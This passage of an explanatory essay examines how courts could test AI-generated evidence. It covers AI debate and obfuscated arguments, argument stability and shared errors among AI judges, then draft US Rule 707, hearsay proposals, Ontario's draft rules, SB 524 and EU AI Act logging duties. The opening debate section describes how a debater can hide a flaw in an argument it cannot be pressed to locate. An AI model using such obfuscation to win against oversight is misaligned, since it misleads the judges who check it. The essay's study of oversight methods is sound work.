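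Suppose Alice's argument needs ten claims to be true, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and adds that they cannot all be true, so the argument fails. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases where the claim is true and loses 0.9 in the one where it is false, which averages to zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows something about the claims that Bob's probabilities do not reflect, so a flaw that she cannot locate no longer helps her.

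An honest Alice can still win even if Bob gives true claims low probabilities, but her argument must meet two conditions. She must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the conclusion must not be too sensitive to changes in any of them. The second condition is called stability: an argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each smaller claim changes with a probability of at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρ* × *ε*.

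A chain of ten claims that must all be true has a *ρ* of 10. If each claim fails a tenth of the time and no two fail together, some claim fails every time, and so does the conclusion. A majority is more robust. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works. An opponent must overturn 15 of the 60, or a quarter, to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. With *d* levels of division below the original question, an honest prover can count on a reward of only 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1). For two levels, that is 1/64 for the majority and 1/1,000 for the chain.

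In the 02:14 case, an accusation that rests on several independent records would be more stable than one that needs all of its 400 inferences to be correct. The method rejects even a true argument if it is too delicate. That is reasonable for an accusation, so the accuser should be the prover. If the employee had to prove innocence this way, a true but complicated explanation could fail.

The method also has a practical limit, because Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each level. With three claims this factor is 512, but with ten it is more than a billion. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and became co-authors of the corrected paper. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) develops a newer method around the same idea of stability.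 These theorems show that some obfuscated arguments need not defeat an honest opponent, but not how many real investigations produce arguments stable enough for the theorems to apply.

### How a debate differs from a trial

Irving and colleagues compare debate with legal argument, where experts explain difficult matters to judges and juries who know little about them. Lawyers in a trial have fixed sides, whereas both systems in the original form of debate may give the same answer. In many of the experiments, however, debaters had to defend an assigned side, as lawyers do.

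The theory also assumes that the two sides are about equally capable. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the strongest indicator of a debater's persuasiveness was which model it used. If the company pays for the best model and the employee uses a free one, the company may win even if its case is weaker. Lee Castleton had a similar disadvantage when he faced the Post Office's lawyers without one of his own. A panel could make the debate fairer by giving both sides the same model and computing budget.

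But two copies of one model can make the same mistakes. If both Alice and Bob misread the log's time zone, neither will point out the error, and the judge will hear a convincing debate based on the wrong time. Debate tests only the points on which the two sides differ. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) measured judges' accuracy on questions where two models disagreed, which would not include errors that both models shared. The more accurate models in that study disagreed less with each other.

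Adding more AI judges may not help either. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-judge panels from a pool of five AI judges. The best panel was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. As in the agent log experiment, two models may agree only because they made the same guess. Human lawyers can share a misconception too, but a defendant can instruct an expert with a different background and tools.

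The two sides also need the same evidence. Most of the debaters in these experiments had equal access to the full story or problem. The sub-postmasters and the Cybercheck defendants did not. If only Alice can search the server log, Bob may never discover line 18,206. If the company gives both of them an edited log, they will debate the edited version, and the judge will check a line that is in the log but false. The evidence therefore has to be hashed and disclosed to both sides before the debate.

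Some evidence will be missing even when everyone is honest. In a criminal court, the prosecution loses if it can't prove its case. In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues suggest letting a debater admit ignorance and rewarding it if it can show that the ignorance is justified. The experiments with stories, detective puzzles and scientific claims gave judges two answers, one of them always right, so they did not measure how well judges recognise a question that the evidence cannot settle. In the 02:14 case, the company might have lost the part of the log that matches process numbers to programs. Bob could not then show that the backup program copied the file, but he should still be able to win by showing that Alice cannot rule it out.

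## Rules for admitting AI findings: US draft Rule 707 and its alternatives

A judge has to decide whether to admit an AI's finding before the two sides can argue about it in court. American federal courts apply a strict test to findings that an expert witness presents, but may apply a much weaker one if an ordinary witness brings the same finding as a computer printout. A committee of judges and lawyers drafted Rule 707 to close this gap, but put it aside in May 2026 for further study.

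### A finding without an expert

Suppose the employee in the 02:14 case loses their job and sues, and the company wants a federal jury to see its agent's report. If the company calls a forensic expert who relied on the agent, Rule 702 applies, and the company must show that the method is reliable and worked on these logs. It could instead call the IT manager who typed the request and printed the answer. The manager would not be giving an expert opinion, and could not answer the employee's questions about how the agent works.

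The company might not need a witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing that a record came from an electronic process that produces an accurate result. The other side gets notice and can inspect the record and the certificate. However, the certificate only establishes that the record is authentic, meaning it is what the company claims. Like an exact replay, it can prove that the agent wrote the sentence about 02:14 but not that the sentence is true. The employee could still object that the report is unreliable, but it is unclear whether the judge would have to apply Rule 702's test.

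Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, describes this gap in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). His example is a facial recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". The hearsay rule usually stops a witness from repeating what someone else said outside court, because the other side cannot cross-examine that person. The committee thinks this rule probably does not cover AI output, since nobody can cross-examine a machine.

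Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who advised the committee, gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that police use on phones. It can copy a phone's contents and also analyse them to identify the owner's key contacts. Roth told the committee that a judge could currently admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness without scrutiny under Rule 702.

### The 2025 text and the response

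The committee's first version of Rule 707 applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have covered the same statement from a witness. The judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements, as National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) explains. This version exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

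The committee considered amending Rule 702, but it had changed that rule only two years earlier and thought a passage about machines would be out of place in such a general rule. It published draft Rule 707 in August 2025, held two hearings in January 2026 and accepted comments until 16 February. Of the 59 written comments that arrived by the deadline, three supported the rule as drafted, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The May meeting agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives a total of more than 70.

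### Whether the problem exists yet

The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, agreed. She was concerned about somebody feeding a copy of a phone's contents into an AI tool that looks for patterns or infers relationships between people. She did not object to courts admitting the plain copy without an expert.

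The Department of Justice, which conducts federal prosecutions, would prefer no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, called the problem "anticipatory" and argued that judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. In testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness at the January hearings reported looking for a case in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert and finding none.

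These accounts are compatible. A search of court decisions finds only disputes that somebody raised and a judge wrote about, whereas a public defender also sees evidence that leads to a guilty plea. The lack of decisions is therefore weak evidence that the problem is rare. A defendant who does not know that software drew a conclusion will not object to it, so no judge will rule on it. Shapiro's argument about Rule 611 has a similar weakness, since a judge can demand an expert but does not have to, and the defendant cannot predict what the judge will do.

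### Too broad, or an invitation to weak evidence

Many critics accepted the rule's aim but not its wording. The American Association for Justice, a lawyers' association, objected that "machine-generated evidence" could include geolocation data and surveillance footage, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Parties routinely use such material, and proving its reliability each time would add to their costs. English ministers made a similar argument when they resisted bringing back section 69.

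The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free enterprise and limited government, had nearly the opposite worry. It called the rule's goals laudable but predicted that the text would "open the door to more unreliable testimony" (*In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Other critics feared that a rule on AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties to leave the expert out, since they could save the expert's fee and avoid cross-examination.

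Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. She seems right about the law, because the draft would have added a test where there may now be none. But the critics are also concerned about how parties behave. Few lawyers may currently risk offering AI output without an expert, and more might try it if a rule set out what they had to prove. That would depend on how strictly judges applied the test.

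Roth also suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions". This wording would exclude surveillance footage but include a software program's identification of a person in it. It might also include a branch shortfall calculated by Horizon, which a rule limited to AI would probably not cover.

The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed Rule 707, arguing that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard (American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*). Others wanted separate standards for machines. The hearing witness who had found no cases said Rule 702 uses "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" and urged the committee to take the time to write something better.

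The committee decided to keep the two rules aligned. If the standards differed, a judge could apply one test to an output when the company called an expert and another when it did not, and the company would choose the easier test. A judge might also have to apply both tests to an expert who relied on AI.

### Experts or validation tests

Commenters also disagreed about whether a party should ever be able to prove an AI system's reliability without an expert. The committee considered three versions:

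- an expert must always show the judge that the output is reliable
- an expert must ordinarily do so, but other proof may be enough in exceptional circumstances
- an expert must do so and must also testify at the trial, where the other side can cross-examine them

The third version would make a separate rule almost redundant, because Rule 702 already covers experts who testify. The committee preferred the second version. Its reporter, Daniel Capra, explained that unbiased studies and validation tests might establish reliability without an expert, and that this could become more common as the technology develops.

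Validation tests are a better measure of error than an expert's assurance, but a low error rate can mislead a jury. Suppose a company's AI agent wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent employees, and the company runs it on 5,000 people's accounts to find one leaker. The agent will flag about 50 innocent people. Even if it also flags the leaker, about 98 per cent of the people flagged will be innocent. A jury that hears only about the 1 per cent error rate could easily conclude that a flagged employee is 99 per cent likely to be guilty.

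If none of the test logs contained a backup program running under an employee's name, the results would also not show whether the agent can recognise one. Somebody has to explain such gaps to the judge, and the company has little reason to do so. The middle version therefore makes sense only if judges keep the exception narrow. It is hard to see how a written study alone could show that an AI agent's method worked on a particular set of logs when the agent chooses its own steps.

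An expert requirement can also hurt the weaker side, because the rule would apply to whoever offers the evidence. An employee who used an AI model to search the logs might not be able to afford an expert to defend the model's output. But if the model pointed to line 18,206, which names the backup program, the employee could offer that line as evidence without mentioning the model.

### The redraft of May 2026

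The redraft keeps Rule 702's four requirements but writes them out in full. It makes several other changes:

- It applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence.
- The proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence.
- The proponent must give the other side reasonable notice, so that it has "a fair opportunity to meet" the evidence.
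- The exception for simple instruments is gone. A new one covers facts that a judge can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them, such as a distance from Google Maps.

Roth pointed out that to "provide" an expert may not mean calling one to testify, since parties sometimes submit an expert's conclusions in writing. She also wanted judges to be able to excuse late notice for good cause, because a party may not know before trial that it will need an expert.

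The definition of AI comes from a 2020 federal law and covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The committee wanted to make clear that the rule does not apply to material such as emails and phone extractions. The rule would therefore not cover faulty extraction software such as SWGDE's hypothetical browser-history tool. The exclusion that the English Ministry of Justice proposed would also leave out such software.

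Michigan's MiDAS could fall under the definition, even though it used fixed rules, because it made decisions about fraud. Horizon would be harder to include because it added up transactions, and people made the accusations.

The redraft's Committee Note suggests that judges consider whether the system's inputs and training data suit the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. It also suggests looking at what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output. Judges are also encouraged to consider whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to the system, and whether the other side has received the kind of information a human expert would have to disclose.

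The Note advises judges to exclude a result in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. But the proponent can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and show that it rarely makes mistakes. That exception is likely to matter a great deal for large language models, because nobody can fully explain how they arrive at their answers. The parties would then dispute the quality of the tests used to show that the model rarely makes mistakes.

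### What the second party would get

The redraft would meet some of the employee's needs in the 02:14 case much better than others:

| What the employee needs | What the redraft provides |
|---|---|
| The original logs | Nothing; other rules govern disclosure |
| Proof that nobody has altered them | Nothing new |
| A record of the agent's steps | A question for the judge to consider |
| A way to rerun or replace those steps | A question for the judge to consider |
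| The method's error rate | The company must prove reliability, usually through an expert |
| Time and skill | Reasonable notice, but no help in paying an examiner |
| Somebody who can change the result | A judge who can exclude the report |

The two questions for the judge are the weakest part. A judge could consider whether the company kept the agent's logs, find that it did not, and still admit the report. The employee would have no right to see the logs or software, or to have someone rerun the agent. For access and reruns, the Note refers the parties to the rules of civil and criminal procedure, under which disputes like those over Cybercheck's files can arise.

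The burden of proof might indirectly achieve some of what the rule does not require. If judges are likely to exclude output that a company cannot show to be reliable, as a New York judge did with Cybercheck in 2023, the company in the 02:14 case has a reason to save its agent's logs before anyone asks for them. This works only if judges treat missing records as a failure of proof. Courts in Pennsylvania and other states admitted TrueAllele evidence for years before a New Jersey court ordered the release of its code. Two Ohio juries heard Cybercheck evidence because nobody objected in time.

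After a judge admits AI output, the other side can still attack it before the jury. The Note suggests pointing out earlier inconsistent outputs, as a lawyer might with an absent witness's statements. For an AI agent, these could be other runs that gave a different answer. The redraft does not require the company to hand them over, so the employee would have to obtain them through disclosure, if the company had kept them.

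According to the Note, the lack of cross-examination remains a concern, and judges should consider warning juries not to assume that machine output is reliable. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which comments on proposed court rules, asked the committee to examine the same problem in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* (LCJ), questioning whether anyone could meaningfully test admitted AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. A warning would not help a jury work out what had gone wrong. The employee's own examiner could explain the backup program to the jury, but at the employee's expense.

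Rule 707 would have changed few past court disputes over AI and forensic software. Most took place in state courts, which have their own rules, though many states model theirs on the federal ones. In most of the disputes, the party offering the evidence also had an expert, so rules on expert evidence already applied. Adam Mosher testified as an expert in the Black and Mahdi trials, and Charles Ranson was one in *Weber*. The redraft would matter more for AI agents, because a non-expert can easily read their reports aloud. It would not apply to the company's own disciplinary hearing.

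### Where the draft stands

On 7 May 2026, the committee agreed that the redraft had changed enough to need another round of public comment. It decided not to start one yet, and recommended no action on the rule to its parent committee, which met in June. It planned to hear from AI experts and practising lawyers at its autumn meeting, where it would also discuss a separate draft on deepfakes. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) lists that meeting for 15 October.

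The rule looks unlikely to be adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, and mentions concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

Furman had noted in May that a new rule published that summer could not take effect before December 2028. After the committee decided to wait, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years away. It added that the wait might show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. The size of the problem will be hard to judge unless somebody counts the cases in which parties offer AI output without an expert, including those that end in a plea.

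### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks courts already have a better tool than draft Rule 707 in the hearsay rule, and he proposes expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. In the abstract of his article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he agrees with the committee that the current rules leave a gap. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. If a neighbour had told the officer this, it would normally be hearsay, and the judge would exclude it.

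The proposal is attractive because judges and lawyers deal with hearsay constantly. The officer's testimony about ChatGPT would be inadmissible unless the prosecution found an exception, and no one would have to hold a hearing on how ChatGPT works. The committee's objection that nobody can cross-examine an AI could also support Bellin's proposal. If courts should exclude an absent person's statement because nobody can question that person, they have at least as strong a reason to exclude a machine's statement.

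Bellin does not want to exclude all AI statements, so the effect of the proposal would depend heavily on its exceptions. One existing exception covers records that a business makes routinely. Once the business shows that a record qualifies, the opponent must show that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. If courts applied this exception to AI without changes, a company whose agent reviewed the server logs every night might be able to use the resulting reports as evidence. The employee would then have to show why the reports were unreliable, possibly without access to the agent, whereas Rule 707 would require the company to prove that they were reliable.

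Hearsay rules seem best suited to casual uses of AI, such as an officer repeating a chatbot's opinion. For a system that produces thousands of similar reports, the opposing party would be better off under a rule that makes the party offering the evidence prove reliability every time.

### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules that could require more information than Rule 707 does. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that a court could require the party offering AI-generated evidence to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts. It could also require evidence that the system is valid and reliable. The committee revised the draft after consulting lawyers and sent it to the province's attorney general. In early November 2026, the committee's chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, expected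 revised text that month.

The committee struggled most with prompts. In Lauwers's example, asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues would produce a materially different answer from asking it to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity. But a prompt written for a lawsuit may reveal a lawyer's strategy, which solicitor-client privilege arguably protects. The draft therefore leaves disclosure to the judge. A party may keep its prompts secret, but the judge may then refuse to admit the evidence.

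This seems a sensible compromise. Du and colleagues found that a suggestion in the prompt can largely determine a model's answer, so a report is hard to assess without seeing the prompt. If the company in the 02:14 case told its agent "find out how this employee took the customer file", the employee needs to know that. Lawyers can also avoid most of the conflict by keeping their strategy out of the prompts they use to produce evidence.

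The request for training data may be less useful. A company that rents a language model usually cannot get a full account of what the developer trained it on, and an examiner could not read that much text anyway. The employee would learn more from the logs that the agent searched and a list of its searches. Ontario's committee is particularly worried about bias, including discrimination that the province's human rights law prohibits, and training data are more useful for investigating bias.

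A separate reform might make such records harder to get. Ontario's courts now require parties to disclose relevant documents. A working group wants them to disclose only the documents they rely on and those they know the other side would need. A company that had never looked at its backup schedule could truthfully say it did not know the employee needed it. The reform would also limit pretrial questioning of witnesses to about three hours in most cases, leaving little time to go through an agent's steps with the person who ran it.

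### Laws that require records

Rules of evidence apply when a case reaches court, by which time the records may no longer exist. With SB 524, passed in 2025, California tried to address this problem at an earlier stage for police reports that officers write with the help of AI, often from body camera audio. The report must disclose that AI helped to write it and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are correct.

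The police must also keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings it drew on. Suppose a report states that a man "reached for his waistband". A defence lawyer with the first draft can see whether the software or the officer introduced those words, then check the recording to find out whether the man was reaching for a phone. The link to the recording is a simple form of evidence binding, and the lawyer can use it without knowing anything about the model.

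Defence lawyers still have to request these records under the usual disclosure rules, because SB 524 gives the defence no new right to them. The law covers the writing of reports, not the analysis of a disk or server. An AI agent investigating a break-in makes hundreds of choices before it writes anything, and a first draft would show few of them.

The European Union's AI Act, which is broader, requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically. Organisations that use these systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The high-risk list includes some systems that police use to assess the reliability of evidence, and some that employers use to monitor workers or decide whether to dismiss them. An agent built for general security work might not qualify as high-risk, even if an employer later used its report to dismiss somebody.

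Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The employee could learn from this that an AI agent had linked the account to the copied file. The explanation would not necessarily include the log entry or the agent's searches, and the Act gives regulators, not the person accused, access to the automatic logs.

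Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the police and employment systems described here.

Six months is also a short time to keep a log that somebody may need in a dispute. Phillip Mendoza's lawyers received a report about a shooting from two years earlier, and many sub-postmasters waited far longer to challenge Horizon's figures. California's approach of keeping the draft for as long as the report would suit an agent's logs better, because the evidence would then be kept for as long as the accusation is on file.
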